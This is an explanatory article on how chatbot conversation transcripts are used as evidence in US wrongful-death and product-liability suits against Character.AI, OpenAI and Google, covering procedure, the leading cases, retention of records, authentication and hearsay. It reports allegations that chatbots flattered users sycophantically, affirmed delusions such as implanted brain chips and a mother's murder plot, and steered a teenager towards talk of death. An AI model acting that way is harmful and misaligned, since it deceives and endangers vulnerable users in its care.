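# Chatbot conversation transcripts as evidence in wrongful death and product liability suits against AI companies

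## The lawsuits and the legal terms needed to follow them

Since 2024, families and injured users in the United States have sued the makers of chatbots over suicides, killings and psychological breakdowns. Their main evidence is the transcript, the saved text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot, in whatever form it reaches a court. Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful death suit of this kind in October 2024, against Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, a companion chatbot, which is designed to play a character or keep the user company. Most of the later suits concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, and one concerns Google's Gemini. Both are assistant chatbots, general-purpose programs that people use for schoolwork and office work, but some users in these cases came to treat them as a confidant or even a wife.

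Transcripts carry so much weight because the user was usually alone during the conversation and is often dead by the time of the lawsuit, and the chatbot cannot testify. Relatives tend to learn about the conversations late and in pieces. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias to suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family had never worried about the boy's use of ChatGPT, and then waited three months without information while Lebanese police examined his devices. Habib now argues from the text of the conversations. In an interview for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three of his son's sessions.

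The company usually has a fuller record of the conversation than the family does. Its stored copy, the server record, includes data the user never sees, such as timestamps, the model version and moderation scores. A plaintiff generally has to sue before requesting that record, which is one reason the stages of a lawsuit matter here.

### From complaint to verdict

A civil suit begins with a complaint, the document in which the plaintiff makes claims, not yet proved, about what happened and which legal rules the defendant broke. The plaintiff's lawyers write it and choose which lines of the transcript to include.

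Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss or, in California state courts, a demurrer. They argue that the allegations, even if true, give the plaintiff no right to relief, so the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. A judge who lets a claim go forward has therefore decided a question of law and has made no finding about what a chatbot wrote or how it affected anyone. News coverage often blurs the distinction between the two. The best-known ruling in the field, the May 2025 decision in Garcia's case, came at this stage. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the federal court in Florida refused in part to dismiss claims that included strict liability and negligence, and later denied a request to certify the ruling for an early appeal.

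The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs in these cases want server records, safety test results and internal messages, while defendants want the user's medical files, other devices and anything else that might explain a death. The lawyers who asked for a joint proceeding against OpenAI told the court to expect terabytes of stored data, along with depositions (sworn interviews) of company staff and experts.

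Once the evidence is in, either side may ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter and that the judge can therefore decide the case without a jury. Allegations alone are no longer enough at this stage. A lawyer could quote a transcript in the complaint, but it must now be in a form that a court would admit. If a dispute remains, the case goes to trial, where a civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial.

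The parties can settle at any point, and most civil suits in the United States end before trial. If a case settles, the court never decides the factual questions.

### Who is suing, and on what theory

When a user has died, the relatives normally bring two claims. A wrongful death claim belongs to the survivors and seeks compensation for their own loss, such as the dead person's financial support and companionship. A survival claim is the suit the dead person could have brought had he or she lived, and it passes to the estate or to a "successor in interest". The captions of the California cases show both claims. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which joined twelve suits against OpenAI, Christopher and Alicia Shamblin appear "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son Zane, meaning that they are suing both for their own loss and in his place.

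Lawyers look for different things in the same transcript depending on the claim. In a survival claim, they look for what the user went through before death, and the conversation may be the closest thing to a diary of it. In a wrongful death claim, the user's ties to the family matter too, and a conversation full of complaints about parents or a spouse can help either side. The distinction also affects how much plaintiffs can recover, since in California punitive damages ordinarily come through the survival claim.

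Plaintiffs rely on two theories of liability, negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to do what a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the maker is liable if a defect in the product caused the injury, even if the maker took every reasonable care. Under either theory, plaintiffs usually allege both a design defect and a failure to warn. A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, present in every unit, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about.

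The plaintiffs bring both strict liability and negligence claims, each for defective design and for failure to warn. The cover page of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists these four claims, along with claims under California's business code and its Unfair Competition Law, and one for "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a protective task and doing it badly. Lawyers plead in the alternative, offering several legal theories at once, because they cannot know which one a judge will throw out. A judge might reject the strict liability claims, for example, because strict liability applies only to products and OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a service.

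In a strict liability claim, the transcript is an example of how the product performed. A negligence claim also requires evidence of what people at the company knew and did, which the user's own copy of a conversation is very unlikely to contain.

Fortune (2025) lists assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter among the claims in seven suits filed in California courts in November 2025. Although these claims sound criminal, the suits are civil, and no one can go to prison as a result of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite two sections of the California Penal Code to support claims for damages.

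### The leading cases

Public reports up to early December 2026 show no verdict in any of the cases below. One has settled and the rest are at or near the start, so almost everything said about what these chatbots did to their users is still allegation.

| Case | Filed | Court | Product | Alleged harm | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Oct 2024 | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Character.AI | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settlement, Jan 2026; terms not public |
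| Raine v. OpenAI | Aug 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT | Suicide of a 16-year-old | In the San Francisco coordinated cases |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | 6 Nov 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco superior courts | ChatGPT | Four suicides; psychological harm to three survivors | In the San Francisco coordinated cases |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI (Adams estate) | Dec 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT | Killing of an 83-year-old woman by her son | In the San Francisco coordinated cases |
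| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Federal, San Francisco | ChatGPT | Suicide of the son, aged 56 | Judge refused to halt it, Apr 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Mar 2026 | Federal, San Jose | Gemini | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Pending |
| Joshi v. OpenAI (Florida State University) | 2026 | Federal, Florida | ChatGPT | Mass shooting by a user, Apr 2025 | OpenAI asked for dismissal, Sept 2026 |
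| Tumbler Ridge suits | Apr 2026 (7) and Sept 2026 (30) | Federal, San Francisco | ChatGPT | School shooting by a user, Feb 2026 | Pending |
| Habib, Hill, Works and Gates v. OpenAI | 14 Oct 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT | Suicide of a 15-year-old (Habib); psychosis (Hill, Works) | Habib in the coordinated cases; counsel expects the others to join |

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The parties reported a settlement in January 2026 and have kept its terms private. No jury weighed her son's conversations. In 2025 the judge declined, for the time being, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, and that ruling stands, though no higher court has reviewed it.

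Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, according to Edelson PC (2026), the firm that represents them. Their son Adam died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines rely on the company's records as well as their son's messages. They allege that OpenAI documented the themes of the conversations in detail and had the technical means to stop them, but let them continue.

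The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Garcia, filed the seven suits of 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. All seven complaints concern GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Fortune reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin for technology companies from the law firm McGuireWoods, notes the allegation by the parents of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Kate Fox makes a similar argument about her husband, Joe Ceccanti. According to her lawyers' account in Tech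 Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he was among the earliest users of ChatGPT and had no trouble with it until GPT-4o arrived. She wants damages and an injunction, a court order that would make the company change its practice.

In the one suit over Gemini, Joel Gavalas alleges that the chatbot drew his son Jonathan into a delusion that it was his conscious, captive wife, and sent him on a mission that could have killed many people. No attack took place, and Jonathan killed himself days later. Google gave its own account of the conversations, saying that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether Google's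 human reviewers had ever received an alert about the most alarming exchanges. Google's own records might show whether they had, which the text of the conversations does not.

Two groups of cases concern users who allegedly attacked other people, and the plaintiffs in them never used the chatbot. These cases depend on a duty to protect third parties, a possible obligation to act, for example by calling the police, when a user threatens someone else. OpenAI denies that it had this duty in the Florida State University case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

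That first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI has said that its abuse detection identified the shooter's account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and that it considered alerting the police. It has acknowledged that it did not alert them. The shooter later used a second account to get around a ban. Families of seven people killed or injured sued on 29 April, with the central allegation that OpenAI had flagged the account for gun violence and planning and told no one (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised publicly the week before. Thirty more plaintiffs, all present at the shooting, sued on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) mentions students, teachers and a principal among them. The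 premier of British Columbia, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) adds that the province intends to join the litigation if it can do so without getting in the families' way. The parties also disagree over the sealing of the shooter's conversations.

The suits of October 2026 allege a wider range of harm. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works survived. Their lawyers allege in a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) that ChatGPT manipulated the two over several months and that this brought on psychosis. They also describe Mathias Habib as a boy with no history of mental illness and say the chatbot led him, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering and death as freedom. In another California suit that month, over medical advice, the parents of a Chinese woman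 with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

State governments have also begun suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. A deception claim depends largely on what a company told the public, and a state can pursue it without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. Transcripts are therefore likely to play a smaller part in these suits than in the families'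 suits.

### How the San Francisco cases came together

California allows one judge to take charge of suits from several counties when they share important questions of fact or law. In November 2025 the lawyers behind that month's seven suits petitioned the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to do this with those seven and Raine. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and that OpenAI would raise the same defences in each. A single judge could avoid repeated rounds of discovery and the risk of contradictory rulings, in an area where appeal courts had so far given little guidance.

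OpenAI filed a brief in support of the petition. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the executor of the Adams estate, opposed it. Both are clients of Edelson's firm. The Council assigned a judge to the petition in December (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard argument on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February. Four more suits had come to light by then, including First County Bank's, so his order covers twelve, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. Murphy left out a thirteenth, Knowlton v. OpenAI, because the court had seen no evidence that the other parties had been properly notified of it.

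The proceeding's official name is ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, no. 5431. The order uses the term "coordination", though news reports often describe the suits as "consolidated". The suits share a judge and pretrial management, but each keeps its own plaintiffs and transcripts, and each family must still prove that ChatGPT caused their loss.

The order initially slowed the cases. Until a permanent judge took over, San Francisco Superior Court stayed all twelve and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints. Parties who had already exchanged discovery requests still had to negotiate in good faith over disputed answers. The Raines, who had sued more than five months earlier, had opposed the delay.

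Judge Ethan P. Schulman now presides. On 4 August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if the lawyers failed to cooperate. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is also a defendant. The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. Public reports give no trial date.

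### Two courts and one set of conversations

The deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, have led to two lawsuits. Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that her estate had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. About three weeks later, his own estate sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, through a different law firm. Its lawyers allege that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was sane, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain, and that enemies wanted to assassinate him. They also allege that it finally convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

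OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second suit or pause it until the state case was over. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The doctrine allows a federal court, in unusual circumstances, to defer to a parallel case in state court. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of forum shopping and of seeking to recover twice for one tragedy.

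On 13 April 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the core of his reasoning. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. Since the state case might leave the second question open, the federal case had to continue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) also stresses the difference between the alleged harms. Seeborg ruled on which court hears which claims and made no finding on whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

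Two sets of lawyers will present largely the same conversations to two courts. The Adams estate has to show in state court what the conversations led Soelberg to believe about his mother, while his own estate has to show in federal court how they affected his will to live. The courts could reach different conclusions. The first judgment may also affect the other case, because American courts sometimes hold a party to the outcome of an issue it has already litigated and lost elsewhere.

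## What a transcript records and when a court may admit it

A chatbot conversation can reach a court as screenshots, the history shown in the app, a file the user exports, or the company's server record. People call all four transcripts, but they contain different information. Proving that a screenshot is genuine does not show what other text the model received or whether the company's software flagged the conversation.

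### Four forms of the same conversation

Screenshots are often the first record of a conversation, because relatives can take them as soon as they unlock a phone. Megan Garcia's complaint includes screenshots of some of her son Sewell Setzer's conversations, as The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) shows. The images need captions to identify him, because Character.AI lets users adopt personas and his messages appear under the names Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero. A screenshot also shows only what fits on the screen and may carry no date.

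The history in the app covers whole conversations, but the user can change it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that regular and archived chats stay in an account until the user deletes them or, in a workplace account, until the employer's retention policy removes them. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it there. Temporary chats do not appear in the history unless the user saves them. The app also usually shows only one version of a conversation. If a user asks for a second version of a reply, or rewrites an earlier message and continues from there, the abandoned text drops out of view.

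ChatGPT users can also request a downloadable archive of their account. In the format OpenAI has long used, the archive includes a readable page and a structured data file. The data file generally gives the time of each message, the model behind each reply, and the abandoned versions of messages that the app hides. A lawyer who prints only the readable page can miss these details.

The server record can also include moderation scores and the instructions the company sent to the model along with the user's words. Its contents depend on what the company chose to log and how long it kept the data.

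| Form | What it usually shows | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The words and labels on the screen at one moment | The rest of the conversation, reliable dates, model version |
| History in the app | Whole saved conversations | Deleted and unsaved temporary chats, hidden instructions, moderation scores |
| Data export | Saved conversations, often with times, model names and abandoned versions | Chats deleted before the export, hidden instructions, moderation scores |
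| Server record | Potentially all of the above, plus moderation scores and hidden instructions | Anything the company never logged or has already erased |

Time matters most for deleted chats, which OpenAI schedules for permanent erasure within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require it to keep them longer. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for safety reasons for up to 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A police inquiry can outlast these periods. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for the police, and by then, on the ordinary schedule, OpenAI would have erased any chat he deleted in his last days. Erasure also does not apply to chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified" and separated from the account. The text of such a chat may survive, but the family would have trouble proving whose it was.

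A court order in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times suspended the deletion of many consumer chats for part of 2025, and OpenAI has said its duty under the order ended on 26 September. A chat that Stein-Erik Soelberg deleted in the weeks before his death in August 2025 might therefore still exist, but one that a user deleted a year later probably would not.

Even a complete set of messages is only part of what the model processed. Companies put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see, ahead of the conversation. ChatGPT can also draw on memories, which are notes carried over from earlier chats, and on custom instructions that the user typed into the settings. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* states that a temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones if the user has left personalisation on. A reply that looks unprompted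 in the transcript may therefore draw on a conversation from months before. If a family alleges that a chatbot brought up death without being asked, an expert would want to see the memories early on.

### Why the text does not explain the reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A different pick early in a reply changes the text used in every later calculation, so two runs from the same starting text can produce very different replies.

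Rerunning a conversation gives only weak evidence for or against a transcript, because a model can reply differently to the same context. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply 2 per cent of the time in a given context. An expert who reran that context 50 times would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous reply (0.98 to the power of 50). The company could not fairly conclude from such a test that the transcript was false. The family also could not conclude from the transcript alone that the reply was typical, since it records only one of the replies the model could have given.

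A fair rerun also needs the same model, system prompt, memories and settings. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the plaintiffs who blame that model can no longer test it in the app as their relatives used it. They would need OpenAI to preserve the old version and give their experts access.

Even a perfect rerun would show only how often a reply occurs. The model calculates each reply using billions of numbers, and nobody can yet fully explain a reply by examining them. The American Association for Justice, the main association of American plaintiffs' lawyers, says in its comment *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the experts who build such systems often cannot say exactly how they work. Asking the chatbot why it wrote something does not help much, because its answer is more generated text, not a log of the earlier calculation. Lawyers have a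 better chance of learning why a company trained or instructed its model in a certain way, because that evidence is in the company's internal documents.

### Relevance, and whether the user read the reply

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern the federal cases, including Gavalas, the Soelberg estate's suit and Tumbler Ridge. California's Evidence Code governs the coordinated cases in San Francisco, though the two sets of rules are similar on most of the points below.

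Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, even slightly. A conversation about suicide shortly before the user's suicide easily meets this test. Relevance is harder to establish for a single reply. If a family offers the reply to show how it affected the user, the user must have read it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the similar example of a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind, which matters only if that person heard it. The judge does not have to be convinced that the user read the reply, only that a jury could reasonably find that the user did.

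A user's next message usually shows whether they read the chatbot's reply, because it responds to that reply. The last reply in a conversation has no next message. A server record can show when the model produced it, and perhaps that the app delivered it, but may not show whether anyone was still looking at the screen. This could matter a good deal, because families often build their case on a final exchange.

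Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Defendants could invoke this rule to exclude a few shocking lines taken from thousands of pages. But a judge is more likely to admit the lines with added context, since the opposing party may ask for any other parts of the conversation that should in fairness be considered with them.

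### Authentication

The party offering a transcript must show that it is what they claim it is. Rule 901 sets a low threshold. The judge needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the transcript genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. For example, a mother can testify that she opened her son's account and photographed the conversations in it. Personal details in the conversations, such as family nicknames and school troubles, also help because a stranger would be unlikely to know them.

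Rule 902 allows some records in without a live witness if a qualified person signs a certificate that a business kept them in the ordinary course or that an electronic system produced them reliably. For business records, the text that Counsel Stack reprints requires written notice to the other side and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

A certificate proves only part of a record, as the Third Circuit established for Facebook chats in *United States v. Browne* (2016). Prosecutors relied on a certificate from Facebook's records custodian. Law Journal Newsletters' *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Facebook Chat Evidence* (2016) quotes the court as saying that a custodian can confirm that certain accounts exchanged messages on particular dates or at particular times, but cannot vouch for the contents. The court still upheld the conviction because other evidence tied the chats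 to Browne.

*Browne* applies to the user's half of a chatbot conversation because OpenAI, like Facebook, doesn't know firsthand who was typing, for example on a shared family computer. But Facebook only carried messages between two people, while OpenAI's own system generated the replies. An engineer could testify about how that system produces and stores them. Many federal courts also treat a document as authentic when the party objecting to it produced it in discovery, so a company would have a hard time disputing that a server record it handed over is real.

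A party can also authenticate a transcript under Rule 901(b)(9), by showing that a process or system "produces an accurate result". For a transcript, the logging has to be accurate, meaning that the stored text matches the text the user saw. The rule's phrase is awkward for a chatbot because the family does not claim that the replies were accurate, and may claim that they were dangerously false. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online pages, an October 2025 memo to the Advisory Committee discussed the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that repeal could make simpler machine records harder to authenticate.

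A general warning that screenshots are easy to fake will not keep them out of evidence. The Advisory Committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because the defendant had not connected it to the messages in the case. The Committee has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes along the same lines. A challenger would first have to offer evidence that generative AI was used to fabricate the item, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The Committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem. The draft concerns fabricated items, such as an AI-made image of a conversation that never took place, so it would not cast doubt on a genuine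 ChatGPT conversation merely because an AI wrote half of it.

### The user's words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what the speaker said is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, who has died in most of these cases.

The hearsay rule still does not exclude much of what the user wrote, because Rule 803(3) makes an exception for statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time, including feelings, plans and intentions. A message saying that life feels pointless is admissible to show despair. The exception does not cover memories used to prove what happened. If a boy wrote that his father had ignored him for years, a lawyer could use the message to show how he felt about his father but not, under this exception, to prove that the father had ignored him.

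Other messages are not hearsay, because nobody offers them to prove that what they say is true. If a user typed that he was 14, his family could offer the message to show that the company's system had received a sign of his age, and prove the age itself with a birth certificate. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits can use the shooter's messages the same way, because they need to show what reached OpenAI, whether or not everything the shooter wrote was true.

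The company can use the same messages more directly. A party's own statements are not hearsay when the opponent offers them, and a 2024 amendment applies this rule to a dead person's statements when the estate sues in that person's place. The committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* gives the example of an estate suing over harm the dead person suffered, where any statement admissible against that person is equally admissible against the estate. A defendant could therefore offer a message in which the user described suicide attempts from years before, as proof that they happened. The estate, by contrast, must fit each of the user's messages into a hearsay exception to offer it for its truth.

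The amendment applies when a claim is "directly derived" from the speaker. A survival claim clearly is, but a federal court might have to decide whether the relatives' own wrongful death claim is too. Section 1227 of California's Evidence Code removes the hearsay objection when a defendant offers the dead person's statements against the plaintiffs in a wrongful death action.

### The chatbot's words

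Under the federal definitions, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, a "statement" is a person's assertion and a "declarant" is the person who made it, so software cannot be a declarant. The Ninth Circuit applied this logic in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) to a map marker that Google Earth had placed and labelled with coordinates automatically. It held that the marker was not hearsay and that concerns about malfunction or tampering fall under the authentication rules. internetcases (2025) describes a later decision that relied on a case about fax transmission logs and found a consensus among federal appeals courts that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay. California law also requires a human declarant, according to Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts*.

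A chatbot's reply has little in common with a fax log. Haub Advocacy, a blog at Pace University's law school, contrasts passive instruments such as breathalysers with systems designed to sound human, whose answers do more than record an observable fact. The contrast is fair, but the Advisory Committee has offered a reason not to apply the hearsay rule to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so a judge who distrusts its output needs a test of reliability instead.

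The debate hardly matters for most of the replies in these cases, because the plaintiffs do not offer them as true. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he had computer chips in his brain. Its lawyers want the jury to hear this because it was false and, they say, because he believed it, so the reply would not be hearsay even if a human had written it. The same reasoning helps the defence. Google can point to the messages in which, by its account, Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis line, because they matter as evidence that he received the referral.

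The truth of a chatbot's statement matters when the chatbot describes itself or its maker. If a reply said that the company had trained the model to keep users talking, a plaintiff might want to use it as an admission. The reply is admissible against the company under the opposing-party rule if it is the company's own statement, and the hearsay rule does not apply if it is nobody's statement. In either case, the reply may still be unreliable, because models produce confident, false descriptions of their own training. A judge could exclude it under Rule 403 as likely to mislead the jury.

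A server record mixes these categories. Timestamps and moderation scores come from machines. A comment that an employee typed after reviewing a flagged account is a person's statement, which a plaintiff would offer under the opposing-party rule or the business records exception.

### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

The reliability test that the Advisory Committee had in mind is proposed Rule 707. Rule 702 requires an expert witness to use sound methods, but a party might avoid that requirement by giving the jury a machine's conclusion without an expert. The draft of Rule 707 published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to such "machine-generated" evidence.

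Critics thought that wording far too broad. The American Association for Justice warned that lawyers might have to defend the time stamps on ordinary text messages, because a phone holds both words that people wrote and data that the device made. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. On 7 May the Advisory Committee postponed action and prepared a redraft that covers only "artificial intelligence", adds a duty to notify the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert. In June its parent body took no action on the rule and sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium was scheduled for October 2026, and in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ urged the organisers to ask whether parties can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

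Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

If the proposed rule did take effect, it should not apply to the ordinary use of a transcript, because both drafts cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A family offers ChatGPT's replies to show the jury what the product did, not as an opinion to be trusted. It would be strange to apply the rule to those replies, because a company could then keep its chatbot's words out of court by not understanding how the chatbot works. The redraft's commentary advises judges, in most cases, to find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it.

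Whether the rule covers moderation scores is less clear, and may depend on what the plaintiff offers them to prove. If a classifier gave a message a high score for suicide risk, the plaintiff can offer the score to show that the company's system had registered a warning, even if the score was wrong. A plaintiff who offers it to prove that the user was suicidal is using it like a psychiatrist's opinion, which is the kind of use the drafters had in mind. The rule would also apply if a lawyer had an AI model sort ten thousand messages into "sycophantic" and "neutral" and gave the jury the totals without an expert.

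### The replies that Sewell Setzer is said to have rewritten

Character.AI lets users edit a character's replies, so words that a transcript attributes to the chatbot may be the user's. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* quotes Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, as saying after Garcia sued that her son, Setzer, had rewritten some of the character's replies "to make them explicit" and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. This is a company's statement to a news organisation about its own investigation, and no court has made a finding on it.

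Despite the edits, Garcia's own testimony would be enough to authenticate a screenshot as a picture of what was in her son's account. If she offered it as proof of what the model had generated, she would need more, because an edited line would not be what she claimed. The screen itself may show which replies were edited. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), Character.AI puts an "edited" label on replies that users have changed. Lawyers for two Texas families who sued the company in December 2024 said that none of the logs they cited had been edited. Where a label does appear, it does not show the original wording or how much of it remained.

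Editing also changes how the hearsay rule applies. A line that Setzer wrote for the character is a person's writing, even though the transcript attributes it to the chatbot. Either side might use it as evidence of his state of mind, and Character.AI could argue that it shows what he wanted from the character. Garcia could answer that a product for teenagers should not have let a 14-year-old write such scenes and then continued them. That answer depends on how the model replied next. A model normally responds to the edited version of the conversation, so even a reply that Setzer left unedited may have been shaped by his earlier edits.

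If Character.AI offered Ruoti's statement at trial to prove that the edits took place, it would be hearsay. The company would need a witness with first-hand knowledge or, better, a server record showing the original reply, the replacement and the time of the change. Garcia could have used the statement, because what an employee says about his own area of work can be used as evidence against his employer.

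The claim concerns only sexually explicit replies, so it bears mainly on Garcia's allegation that the company designed its product to be hyper-sexualised. Ruoti did not tell CBS News that Setzer had rewritten the final exchange, in which his mother says the character asked him to come home.

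## How transcripts are obtained, withheld and made public

A dead user's relatives can copy the conversations from an unlocked phone or logged-in account, request them from the company as executors, or sue and demand them in discovery. People whom the user attacked can usually get them only by suing. Even after lawyers obtain a transcript, a confidentiality order may stop their client from reading it, and a judge decides how much of it the public sees.

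### Access without a lawsuit

Relatives can get transcripts most quickly from a phone that someone can unlock. If the ChatGPT app is still signed in, they can photograph the history and request a data export from the settings. OpenAI normally sends the download link to the user's registered contact address, so they need access to that too. Typing anything into the app at this stage is risky because a new message changes the history, may create new memories, and gives the company a reason to question the rest of the record.

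If the phone is locked, relatives may be able to use state law to get the transcripts. Most states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that sets out when a company must give an executor the contents of an account. When there is no will, a probate court appoints an administrator, who has the same rights. Parents of a dead teenager therefore usually need a court appointment before they can ask for anything under this law.

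Under the model law, instructions the user left through a company's online tool take priority, followed by the user's will and then the company's terms of service. Only some companies offer such a tool. Google's Inactive Account Manager, for example, lets users name someone to receive their data. Few people who die at 16 or 23 have left any instructions. Without instructions, the company must give the executor a catalogue of the user's electronic communications (roughly, who wrote to whom and when) and the user's other digital assets. It does not have to hand over the contents of the communications unless the user consented or a court orders it.

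The drafters were thinking of email, and a chatbot conversation is hard to classify under this scheme. If it counts as the content of a communication, the executor needs consent or a court order. If it is closer to a document in online storage, the executor should get it by default. The model law's definition of protected content comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute that restricts when certain providers may disclose the contents of users' communications. A ruling that the federal statute does not cover ChatGPT would therefore also help executors.

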